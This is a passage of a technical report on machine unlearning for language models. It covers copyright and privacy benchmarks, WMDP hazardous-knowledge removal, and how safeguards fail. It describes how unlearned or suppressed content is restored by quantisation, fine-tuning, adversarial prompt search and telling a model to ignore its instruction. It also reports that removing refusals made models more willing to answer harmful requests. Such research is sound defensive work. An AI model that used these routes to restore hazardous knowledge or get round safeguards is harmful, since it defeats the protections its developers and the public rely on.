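For the second estimate, GPT-4 listed about 1,500 names and expressions typical of the books and suggested neutral replacements, such as "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts and "Skyball" for Quidditch. Eldan and Russinovich put the replacements into the text and recorded the original model's predictions. They then trained the model to make the same predictions when given the real text. The unlearning took about one hour of processor time, compared with 184,000 hours for the model's original training.

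Before unlearning, the model named Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger as Harry's two best friends. Afterwards it named "a talking cat and a dragon". Its familiarity score for the books, based on 300 prompts, fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while its scores on seven general benchmarks fell by at most 0.026. Eldan and Russinovich found a few leaks. For example, the model still listed Hogwarts among famous fictional schools, though it placed the school in an invented "Harry Hex" series. They published the model and invited others to look for more.

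Shostack (2024), in *The Boy Who Survived*, tested the unlearned model with ten prompts. Two answers mentioned Harry Potter, although one credited the books to Terry Pratchett and the other to Michael Scott. Two more came close, with a "Harry Harris" series and a villain called Voldemar Grunther. Ten prompts is a very small sample, and the wrong names suggest that unlearning had damaged the model's knowledge. But the model still connected the word "muggle" with Harry Potter, the sort of link that Eldan and Russinovich had set out to break. The unlearning also failed in other languages. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that the model readily identified Harry, Dumbledore and Snape when asked in Russian.

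None of this directly shows whether the model can reproduce Rowling's sentences, which is what a copyright court would ask. The familiarity score measures whether the model knows about Hogwarts, which is mostly a matter of facts and ideas. A better test for copyright divides the length of a text by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it. If a 10-token prompt yields 40 tokens of the novel, the model must be supplying most of them. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this ratio was the same for Harry Potter text before and after the unlearning.

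### Why gradient ascent ruins models

Eldan and Russinovich's method relies on GPT-4 to identify expressions typical of a book, and they doubted that it would work as well on non-fiction. Gradient ascent needs only the forget set. Let $\pi(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the model continues a prompt $x$ with the text $y$. Ordinary training raises $\log \pi(y\mid x)$, and gradient ascent lowers it.

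Gradient ascent has no natural end point, because the log-probability it lowers can fall forever. Reducing a token's probability from one in a thousand to one in a million counts for as much as reducing it from nearly one to one in a thousand. For a token with probability $p$, the gradient on its score has size $1-p$, which is only 0.01 when the memorised word has a probability of 99%, but 0.999 once that probability has fallen to one in a thousand. Gradient ascent therefore starts slowly on well-memorised text and pushes hardest after the model has stopped producing it. The same weights also handle grammar and everything else the model has learned, so the damage spreads to those abilities.

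Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result "catastrophic collapse". In one of their experiments, forgetting was best after six training steps, then got much worse, and the model ended up writing gibberish. A developer could try to stop at the right moment, but that moment varied between cases with no clear pattern.

Most developers of these methods therefore add a second term that trains the model on a retain set or keeps its predictions on that set close to the original model's. The two terms can push the weights in opposite directions. Ren and colleagues describe a variant that scales their effects on the weights to equal strength before combining them, so that neither dominates.

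### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang, Lin and colleagues' own method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), slows the push down as the text disappears. It comes from a relative of RLHF that trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a reward model. NPO treats each text in the forget set as the worse answer and leaves out the better one. Its loss is

$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)\right],\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

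where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before unlearning and $\beta$ is a number the developer chooses. Write $r=\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the probability of the text now divided by its probability at the start. The loss for one text is then $\frac{2}{\beta}\log(1+r^{\beta})$. Differentiating this with respect to $\log\pi$ gives the weight

$$\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}},$$

by which NPO multiplies the gradient ascent step.

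At the start $r=1$, so the weight is 1 and the two methods do the same thing. With $\beta=0.1$, the weight falls to 0.54 at $r=e^{-10}$, to 0.24 at $r=e^{-20}$ and to about 0.013 at $r=e^{-50}$. For a simple kind of model, Zhang, Lin and colleagues proved that the distance from the starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO.

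Suppose a memorised passage has 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99. If unlearning lowers them all equally, $r=e^{-50}$ means that each token now has a probability of about 0.36. The whole passage has a probability of about $10^{-22}$, so users will almost certainly never see it, and NPO barely lowers its probability any further. But 0.36 is high for a single token, and the right word could still be the model's first choice at many points. The passage's probability also lies within the range of cut-offs, $10^{-27}$ to $10^{-21}$, above which Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues counted text as memorised.

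*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* found in 2025 that NPO, the slower method, removes the targeted data less strongly than gradient ascent does.

### TOFU: forgetting invented authors

It is hard to know how a model would behave if it had never been trained on a real book, because quotations and summaries are all over the web. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *TOFU* by having GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. They trained a model on all 200, had it unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of them, and compared it with a model that was never trained on those authors. They had in mind a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article, which makes TOFU more relevant to erasure requests than tests on famous novels.

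A model that has merely stopped giving the exact answer might still know it. TOFU therefore rewords each correct answer and compares its probability with the average probability of several wrong ones, adjusting for length:

$$R=\frac{\text{average probability of the wrong answers}}{\text{probability of the reworded correct answer}}.$$

If the wrong answers have an average probability of 0.3 per token and the correct one has 0.6, $R$ is 0.5 and the model still gives the correct answer a higher probability. A statistical test then compares the ratios with those of the model that never saw the authors. Researchers treat a *p*-value above 0.05 as successful forgetting, though it only means that the test found no clear difference. With two authors, the test has just 40 questions and can easily miss a real difference.

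None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried worked well. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues repeated the test with 20 authors to forget, NPO with a retain set was the only method that passed while largely preserving the model's other abilities. With careful tuning, it also passed when the model had to forget half or 90% of the authors. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models.

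However, a good TOFU score can be a bad result for a real person. After NPO, the model answered questions about the forgotten authors in fluent sentences with wrong facts. This scores well because a model that had never heard of the authors would guess too. Arve Hjalmar Holmen complained about invented facts, so "I don't know" would be a much better answer for him. But that answer doesn't prove that the model has lost the information, and models trained to give it tend to give it to ordinary questions too.

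### MUSE: news articles and novels

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, tested unlearning on longer, real texts: BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. They began with models that hadn't seen these texts and trained them on the texts before trying to remove them. Their six criteria are:

1. The model no longer repeats the text.
2. It can't answer questions about the content.
3. Nobody can tell that the text was in the training data.
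4. The model keeps its other knowledge.
5. The method copes with large amounts of text.
6. It copes with one request after another.

The third criterion, privacy leakage, matters when being in the training data is itself sensitive. If someone can tell that a patient's record helped to train a model for diagnosing a disease, they may learn that the patient has it. The usual sign that a text was in the training data is that the model gives it an unusually high probability. Unlearning can also reveal the text's presence by pushing that probability far below normal.

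The table gives some of the results for Harry Potter. The text and knowledge columns show word overlap on a scale from 0 to 100. The target for leakage is zero.

| Model | Repeats the text | Knows the books | Privacy leakage | Keeps related knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 59.4 | −57.5 | 66.9 |
| Never trained on the books | 14.3 | 28.9 | 0 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | −25.0 | 0 |
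| NPO | 0 | 0 | −24.3 | 0 |
| NPO, kept close to the original on the retain set | 17.0 | 25.0 | −43.5 | 44.6 |
| Eldan and Russinovich's method, adapted | 18.0 | 55.7 | 56.5 | 63.6 |

Gradient ascent and plain NPO scored zero, but both models had also lost all the related knowledge they should have kept. Even a model that never saw the books scores 14.3 for repeating them, because English sentences share words, so a zero is lower than successful forgetting should produce. NPO's damping evidently wasn't enough by itself. One possible reason is that the training software used in both studies rescales its steps automatically, which may partly undo the damping unless training on a retain set competes with the unlearning.

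NPO with such a pull came closest to matching a model never trained on the books, but the resulting model lost about a third of its related knowledge and still revealed that the books had been in its training data. The adapted version of Eldan and Russinovich's method mostly stopped the model from reciting the novels but hardly affected its knowledge of them. Another version of NPO did much the same on the news articles. The model's score for repeating them fell from 58.4 to 1.2, but its score for answering questions about them fell only from 63.9 to 54.6. That would be quite a good result for a newspaper suing over copyright, but a poor one for someone who wanted the model to forget an article about their bankruptcy.

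Lee and colleagues also tested the methods on four removal requests in a row, each covering about 0.8 million tokens of news. The models generally lost more of their other knowledge with each request. This is a serious problem for erasure requests, which arrive one at a time. Most of them would be far smaller, though, and the study doesn't show how well the methods would handle thousands of tiny requests.

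### A closer match that leaves the weights alone

The MUSE methods look weaker than a newer one, which Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson (2025), in *UCD*, describe as the state of the art on TOFU and the MUSE news articles. They train two small helper models, one on the forget set and one on the retain set. When the large model writes, the software compares the helpers' predictions and subtracts the difference:

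$$\log P_{\text{new}}=\log P_{\text{large}}-\alpha\left(\log A_{\text{forget}}-\log A_{\text{retain}}\right).$$

Suppose the helper trained on the forget set gives the next word a probability of 0.5 and the other helper gives it 0.001. With $\alpha=1$, the large model's probability for that word falls by a factor of 500. If both helpers gave the word the same probability, the large model's probability for it would not change at this step. The software then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to one.

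On the news articles, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with UCD scored 20.5 for repeating the text, 36.4 for knowledge of the articles and 43.9 for knowledge it should keep. A retrained model scored 21.0, 38.1 and 46.2. NPO with a retain set scored 1.0, 28.8 and 34.3, so it removed too much on all three measures. Privacy leakage was 9.6 with UCD and 64.6 with NPO. Suriyakumar and colleagues did not test UCD on the Harry Potter books because they couldn't obtain a version of Llama 2 that had never seen them.

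UCD is very good unlearning by the definition that compares only outputs, but it only suppresses the content because it leaves the large model's weights unchanged. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the helpers. The company must also keep a helper model trained specifically on the text to be forgotten. If that text is someone's medical history, answering an erasure request this way would create a second model that may have memorised it.

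### Compressing the weights brings content back

Even a method that changes the weights may change them too little for the unlearning to survive quantisation, which means rounding the weights so that each takes up less memory. People who run models on their own computers often quantise them first. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) quantised models that had unlearned news articles or the Harry Potter books. Models unlearned with a safeguard for their other abilities had, on average, 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget before quantisation, and 83% after their weights were rounded to four bits each. In one case, which used gradient ascent to unlearn the novels, the share rose from 13% to about 89%.

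The reason is simple arithmetic. Rounding to $N$ bits replaces each weight with the nearest multiple of

$$\Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}},$$

where the maximum is taken over a block of weights. If the largest weight in a block is 0.8, four-bit rounding uses steps of 0.1. Suppose unlearning changed a weight from 0.43 to 0.42. Both round to 0.4, so the compressed model is the same as if the unlearning had never happened. With eight bits the steps would be 0.00625, and the two weights would stay different.

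Unlearning usually changes a model's weights very little, because large changes damage the model. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was at most 0.00001 in three popular unlearning benchmarks, while Meta trained its Llama 3 8B model with a peak rate of 0.0003. Training on the retain set also keeps the weights near their old values. These precautions keep the model useful, but they also make the unlearning easy to reverse.

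This is unusually clear evidence that the content was still in the weights, because rounding them adds no text to the model. People also often round weights for ordinary reasons, so users could restore a novel to a published "unlearned" model simply by shrinking it to fit on a laptop.

As a remedy, Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest making larger changes, but only in the parts of the model that matter most for the content to be forgotten. This reduced the recovery and preserved more of the model's abilities than large changes everywhere would. But the results depended heavily on the exact settings, and the researchers call the resulting models unstable. Even if the content stays forgotten after rounding, further training may bring it back.

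### Can relearning tests prove that content was left?

Further training is the other common way to bring content back. Feng and colleagues cite experiments in which training on a small, unrelated dataset was enough to restore harmful knowledge. In another they cite, five examples restored most of a model's ability to answer questions about hazardous biology. For novels, the closest comparison is Liu and colleagues' experiment, in which training on Murakami's work brought back other authors' books, but those models had been through chat training rather than unlearning.

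Feng and colleagues argue that many such tests don't prove what they seem to, because the test may teach the model the answers. They gave a small Microsoft model multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors, and it then did better on questions about other invented authors it had never encountered. The questions, which GPT-4 wrote, evidently contained patterns that a model can learn to exploit. If an unlearned model improves in the same way, it may have become better at guessing without remembering anything.

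Prompts can also add information that the model itself lacks. Some researchers use software to search for a string of 100 tokens that makes a model reveal information it was meant to forget. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, such a string can carry roughly 1,500 bits of information. One well-known attack answered about 55% of nearly 1,300 four-option questions correctly. Storing those answers takes only about 1,430 bits, so the string could in theory have contained them. Results also depend on the question format. In one experiment, a model chose the right letter 53.9% of the time but gave the right answer in its own words only 26.3% of the time.

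This criticism is strongest for short facts. A date of birth within the last century has about 36,500 possible values, or 15 bits, which is about as much as a single token can carry. If someone finds a strange prompt that makes a model state Max Schrems's birthday, the birthday may well have come from the prompt. The criticism is much weaker for long passages, since nobody can guess a page of *Coraline* from the style of Murakami. A fair test of a short song chorus could count a match only if the prompt is clearly shorter than the chorus. Feng and colleagues recommend tests of this kind as a yardstick, since a success strongly suggests that the text is still in the model, though a failure is inconclusive. Their objection doesn't apply to the rounding experiment, in which nobody gave the model any new text.

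Some newer methods train a model in advance to resist further training, and Feng and colleagues describe early results as promising. Checking that removed content doesn't return after later updates is still an open problem, according to *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research up to August 2026.

### Removal, suppression and the aim of the law

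Even a perfect unlearning method might not give a claimant what the law promises. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that people use "unlearning" for two different goals, removing data from a model and suppressing its outputs, and then assume that either will achieve a law's purpose. More than 30 computer scientists and lawyers wrote the paper. Several work at Google and Microsoft, which have an interest in keeping expectations of unlearning modest, but the paper's main points hold up well.

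Suppressing a model's output leaves the data in its weights, and removing the data doesn't guarantee that the model will stop producing similar content. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, could still produce something very like Mickey Mouse, who appeared in its training data only in people's holiday photographs. A model can also infer a fact about someone who isn't in its training data by combining what a user says about them with what it has learned about similar people. No algorithm can decide exactly what counts as part of the content to be removed.

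Suppose a model has memorised a woman's home address from an old club newsletter. She objects to the processing, and the company has no good reason to keep the address. It could put the newsletter in a forget set and apply NPO. But her husband lives at the same address and hasn't asked for anything, so the company would have to decide whether to include pages about him. The address may also be in the chatbot's search index or in stored conversations, and Xu and colleagues stress that changing the model doesn't remove data from either.

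To test the result, the company could rank her address by probability among all the addresses in her town, before and after rounding the weights, since asking the model where she lives would be a poor test. If her address still ranks higher than it would in a model that never saw the newsletter, the company hasn't removed it. Even if it doesn't, the model might answer with somebody else's address, which would be inaccurate and could send a stranger to the wrong door. She therefore needs the company both to remove her address from the weights and to train the model to decline to answer.

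The Munich court banned OpenAI from keeping the lyrics of nine songs in its models and from reproducing them in answers. Nine songs are a very small forget set compared with the million or so tokens in MUSE, which should make them easier to unlearn. The order still allows ChatGPT to discuss the songs, so meeting MUSE's second criterion, that the model can't answer questions about the content, would remove more than the order requires, although it is close to what the woman wants. MUSE's third criterion, that no one can tell the model was trained on the content, is irrelevant here because OpenAI has never disputed that it trained on the lyrics.

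If OpenAI used NPO to make the lyrics extremely unlikely, it would still be unclear whether the model contained them. GEMA could ask for a court-appointed expert to round the model's weights to four bits and repeat GEMA's original questions. If the model then produced the lyrics of "Atemlos", OpenAI could hardly argue that the test had taught it the song. If it didn't, the expert would still have to try other methods before concluding that the model no longer contained the lyrics.

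## Unlearning dangerous knowledge: the WMDP experiments

Since 2024, researchers have often used a set of multiple-choice questions called WMDP to check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because there is no specific text to look for, as there is with the lyrics of "Atemlos". Unlearning can lower a model's WMDP score almost to the level of guessing, but further training usually restores most of the lost score. Leaving the dangerous texts out of the training data has worked much better.

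The relevant duty is the AI Act's requirement to assess and reduce systemic risks, which gives no individual a right to have this knowledge deleted.

### Deleting a text and deleting an ability

A model's knowledge of viruses comes from thousands of papers, textbooks and web pages, most of them harmless on their own. Deleting any one of them hardly changes what the model can do, and a capable model may work out a missing fact from what is left. Xu and colleagues point out that facts and abilities can come from training records that nobody has identified, so a convenient forget set may omit some of those records.

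Unlearning an ability also lacks a clear standard of success. A developer removing a song can aim to match a model retrained without the lyrics, but to remove an ability, someone must first decide which texts belong to it. Retraining without any paper on how viruses spread would also leave the model with little knowledge of vaccines. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes unlearning for privacy, which starts from particular training records, from unlearning an ability, which starts from examples of the ability that needn't come from the training data. The test for unlearning an ability is how much of it someone can bring back.

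### The questions

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced 3,668 questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, each with four possible answers. WMDP stands for "Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy". The questions cover knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge or a first step towards it, because a public list of real weapons questions would help attackers. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the set cost more than $200,000 to develop.

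The team withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish and used them as a private test. Models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, so the public questions seem a reasonable proxy for hazardous factual knowledge. A model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, though, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

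The test also has a flaw that affects how to read the scores. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing.

### How RMU works

Li and colleagues also developed an unlearning method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). When a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token and passes them to the next layer. RMU trains the model to produce useless activations when the text is about a dangerous subject.

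Let $h(t)$ be the activations for a token $t$ at one chosen layer of the model in training, and $h_0(t)$ those of the original model. The developer picks a random direction $u$, a list of numbers with total length 1, and keeps it fixed. The loss has two parts:

$$L=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert h(t)-c\,u\rVert^2}_{\text{misdirect}}+\alpha\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert h(t)-h_0(t)\rVert^2}_{\text{preserve}}.$$

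The first part is small when every token of the dangerous text produces the same activations, $c\,u$. With a large $c$, these activations are unusually large, which makes them hard for later layers to process. The second part is small when ordinary text produces the same activations as before. The number $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. In practice the method changes the weights of only three layers.

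For biology, the forget set was research papers that the question writers had used, and the retain set was Wikipedia text. RMU does not train on the test questions, because the aim is to unlearn a whole subject from a limited sample.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after RMU. The last column is MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects.

| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | General knowledge |
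|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi 34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Three older methods did much worse on Zephyr. The most effective of them on biology left the model's biology score at 43.8% and lowered its general-knowledge score by almost seven points. RMU is still a common point of comparison. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, reports a newer method that does slightly better than RMU on both measures.

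RMU also removed knowledge in neighbouring subjects, including introductory virology and basic computer security, which the general average doesn't show. Li and colleagues didn't try to unlearn chemistry, because they weren't sure that the gain in safety would outweigh the loss of useful knowledge. They suggest that a company could give the public the unlearned model and let approved users, such as virologists, work with the original.

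### Signs that the knowledge might still be there

After RMU, all three models scored well below the 46% achievable by picking the longest answer. A model that had never studied the subject could still use clues like answer length. The low scores therefore suggest, but don't prove, that RMU disrupts the model's reading of biological text rather than removing facts.

Li and colleagues checked for hidden knowledge by training simple classifiers to read the right answers from the model's activations. The classifiers did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for a jailbreak succeeded on the original Yi model in fewer than 50 steps but still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps on an unlearned one. The researchers left further training out of their threat model, arguing that a company with a closed model can always apply unlearning just before deployment. They said their work didn't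 address relearning in open-weight models.

A low WMDP score doesn't show that anyone has changed the model's weights. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects Zephyr's activations while the model is running and leaves its weights unchanged. The method lowered the cybersecurity score from 43.1% to 26.5%, slightly below RMU's result.

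### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose that the year had been 1949 and that the model had learned that instead. If unlearning removes the date, the resulting weights should be no different in the two cases, apart from the randomness of training. In symbols, with $Y$ the correct answer, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning method,

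$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big)=0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can check this directly, so Deeb and Roger designed a test:

1. Collect facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Make the model unlearn all of them.
3. Train it again on four-fifths of the facts.
4. Ask it about the remaining fifth.

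If the model now answers the last questions correctly, the new training can't have taught it the answers, so they must still have been in the weights. This largely answers the objection by Feng and colleagues that relearning tests may teach a model the knowledge they are meant to detect. As a check, Deeb and Roger gave the same training to a model that had never seen their set of invented birthdays, and it got at most 31.2% of them right.

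They tested three methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B: RMU, gradient ascent combined with a retain set, and training on wrong answers. The facts included a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. When unlearning reduced the model's other performance by no more than 5%, the unlearned model recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining, for facts from the model's original training. Even when RMU was set so high that accuracy on the material to be kept fell to 25%, retraining still brought back most of the forgotten years.

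The 88% somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived, because it includes correct answers from lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60%, for example, a recovery of 88% would mean a score of about 53%. Guessing alone gives 25%, so the model would still have recovered about 79% of the original model's advantage over guessing.

The result was different for the invented birthdays, which the researchers had taught the model in a separate round of training after the original one. After unlearning with two of the three methods, retraining recovered less than 35%, close to the result for the model that had never seen the birthdays, so these two methods may really have removed them. With the third method, RMU, most of the birthdays came back. TOFU and MUSE also add their authors and articles in a separate round of training, so both benchmarks may make unlearning look more thorough than it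 would be for an address the model learned in its main training. A company might also find it easier to remove customer records it added later, but one set of birthdays is weak evidence for that.

The test can detect knowledge that is still in a model, but can't prove that knowledge has been removed. If a method hid each fact in a different place, training on some of them might not uncover the others. The test also works only for separate facts. Practising some programming tasks makes a person better at others, so if a model trained on some tasks improved at the rest, that wouldn't show that it had hidden knowledge. This is a serious limitation when testing for dangerous abilities, which consist partly of planning and solving problems.

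Later work supports this. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods, including some designed to last, and further training defeated all of them.

### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

Lee, Foote and colleagues found out why unlearning that looks perfect can fail. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical. By the definition that compares outputs, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean almost perfectly. Yet when the researchers trained both models on some Korean text, the bilingual model relearned the language much faster than the English-only model learned it.

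They also trained a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the English-only one, a process called distillation. The new model learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only one. Distillation passes on only a model's outputs, not its weights, so knowledge that doesn't appear in those outputs mostly isn't transferred. A developer can therefore unlearn first, with any method that effectively suppresses the unwanted knowledge in a model's outputs, and then distil the result into a new model. This made the unlearning far more durable in the experiments with Korean and arithmetic.

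Distilling into a fresh model costs a great deal of computing. As a cheaper option, Lee, Foote and colleagues only partly damage the unlearned model and then repair it by distillation. The damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ its strength. With $\alpha=0$ nothing changes, and with $\alpha=\beta=1$ the model starts again from random weights. A higher $\alpha$ makes the unlearning last better but also makes the repair more expensive. At its strongest setting, the method resisted relearning as well as a model retrained without the unwanted data, for 60–80% of the computing. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering means checking all of it.

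The result on WMDP was weaker. The method made unlearning harder to reverse in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, but the model's general knowledge score fell by nearly 5%, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee, Foote and colleagues think they repaired the model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as its original training. They may be right, but testing this would take more computing power.

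Many developers already distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones, so adding an unlearning step first would cost them little. In copyright cases, this approach might also be a cheaper way than retraining to remove song lyrics from a model. But the experiments dealt with languages, arithmetic and hazardous knowledge, not memorised songs.

The evidence that distillation removes knowledge is much weaker when researchers test the result only with prompts. *DUET* (2026) trains a model to behave as if it always had an instruction not to discuss Harry Potter. When a model that had actually been given such an instruction was told to ignore it, its score on questions about the books rose from 4.5 to 37.6, almost back to normal. The DUET model's score rose only from 6.0 to 7.3. DUET is therefore harder to bypass than an instruction, but this test does not show whether further training would restore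 the knowledge.

Other researchers try to make the weights resist further training. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (November 2026) combines such a method with NPO on Zephyr. After relearning from a small set of examples, the model with plain NPO answered 63% of the biology questions correctly, about as many as Zephyr before unlearning, while the model with both methods answered 36% correctly. This is a clear improvement, but an attacker could train for longer or with other settings. Deeb and Roger defeated an earlier method of this type by trying many settings.

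### Damage outside the target

Unlearning can affect subjects unrelated to the forget set. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compared a model before and after it unlearned Harry Potter. The unlearned model gave vaguer and less accurate answers about other people and things, and sometimes left blanks. The effect was mild and hardly appeared in two other sets of prompts, so a developer who tested only those would have missed it.

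Unlearning a model's refusals can do more harm. A security company, for example, might use unlearning to stop a model from refusing questions about hacking. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tried this with two models of about seven billion weights and found that they could also become more willing to answer harmful requests in unrelated areas. Adding a small retain set from the affected areas mostly fixed this. Because the experiment removed refusals rather than knowledge, it doesn't show that RMU makes models more compliant, but it does show that developers have to test much more than the subject they meant to change.

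### Leaving the dangerous texts out

O'Brien and colleagues filtered dangerous knowledge out of the training data so that it would not have to be removed from the model later. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Their filter first searched every document for specialist terms. The strictest version dropped any document containing at least two of them, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main training. A milder version passed some of these documents to a small classifier, which decided whether to keep them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. Using this method on an existing model, though, would require training it again, which takes far more computing than the filtering.

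To stop the models from using clues such as the length of an answer, the researchers also had them rate each possible answer separately. On this test the filtered models did no better than chance, and they showed no loss of knowledge in other subjects. The researchers then trained the models for 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of the kind of biology text they had filtered out. The filtering still worked well after more than ten times as much further training as the best safeguards added after training had withstood.

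O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering the training data with circuit breaking, a relative of RMU that also scrambles activations. Further training on harmless Wikipedia text quickly made circuit breaking ineffective but didn't restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models. A hospital could therefore remove a model's protection by accident if it adapted the model to its own documents and circuit breaking was the only safeguard.

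A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. When the researchers put a summary of the relevant paper next to each question, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods work better together, but no combination withstood further training and supplied text at the same time. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone who can search for a paper can also read it without the model. That is reassuring for a weak model that only looks up an answer, but less so for a strong one that can explain the paper to a beginner and answer follow-up questions.

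The models in the study were weak even for their size. The researchers trained them only until the unfiltered one got half of the WMDP biology questions right, and didn't turn them into chatbots. A far more capable model might infer some of the missing facts from the biology that remains. The researchers also concede that an attack using 300 million tokens is short, and that anyone able to run it could afford a longer one. They think an attacker would find it harder to get good training text on real weapons than to pay for the computing.

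Filtering seems to work well for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. It has been less effective against toxic language, perhaps because a model can produce it without specialised knowledge.

### What a provider could claim

Under the AI Act's code of practice, how robust safeguards must be depends on how the provider releases the model, so the same experiment can support a claim that safeguards are robust enough for a closed model but not for an open-weight one.

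| Evidence | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Low WMDP score after RMU | Supports RMU as an extra layer behind filters and refusals | Supports very little |
| Knowledge returns in Deeb and Roger's test | The provider must control fine-tuning and protect the weights | Unlearning alone is not an adequate safeguard |
| Unlearning followed by distillation | Supports a claim of greater resistance, if tests on the provider's own model confirm it | The same, but small experiments are not enough |
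| Filtered training data | Supports a claim that the model lacks the knowledge, unless it can search for it | The best support available, though not against someone who has the missing texts |

For a closed model, RMU can be worth using even though it doesn't remove the knowledge. A user who gets past the refusals reaches a model that performs poorly on the subject, and the provider can refuse requests to fine-tune it on biology. The provider should still describe this as suppression and consider what someone who stole the weights could do with them.

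To argue that its model cannot help with a biological attack, a provider needs more than a low score on factual questions. It would also have to test planning and problem-solving, try to restore the removed knowledge by further training, and repeat the tests with search switched on. Xu and colleagues treat a claim of removal as unsupported if a test is missing, which is a sensible rule here, especially before the weights are published.

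## Exact deletion, and the Apertus model trained to memorise less

Relearning tests can show that a text is still in a model, but not that it has gone. Retraining without the text avoids this problem, because a model can't memorise a document it wasn't trained on. Exact deletion means reaching the same result as retraining, preferably for less money. Another option is to train a model so that it memorises little, as three Swiss institutions did with Apertus, a language model they published in 2025. Both options matter mainly for erasure requests under the GDPR and for copyright claims about copies in the weights.

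### What retraining costs

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates the cost of a training run from the number of computing operations:

$$\text{cost}=\frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak operations per second}\times\text{utilisation}\times 3600}\times\text{price per chip-hour}.$$

In *Apertus*, the model's technical report, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) put the training of its 70-billion-weight version at 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations and about 6 million chip-hours. That implies that the training achieved just under a third of the chips' peak speed. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost $12 million. They estimate that a repeat would realistically take 90 days on 4,096 chips, which would cost about $18 million at the same price.

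On the same assumptions, retraining a model that used 10²⁶ operations, about 15 times as many, would cost roughly $175 million. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 and puts the most expensive training run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4.

A company that retrains a model to delete something already knows which design works, so it needs to repeat only the final training run, which costs far less than developing the model. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training of models it released. Even so, nobody would spend $175 million on one erasure request. Handling 10,000 requests in one retraining would bring the cost down to $17,500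 each, but the GDPR's time limit of one to three months restricts how many requests a company can collect first.

### Training in separate parts

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper way of retraining in *Machine Unlearning* (2019). They call it SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated:

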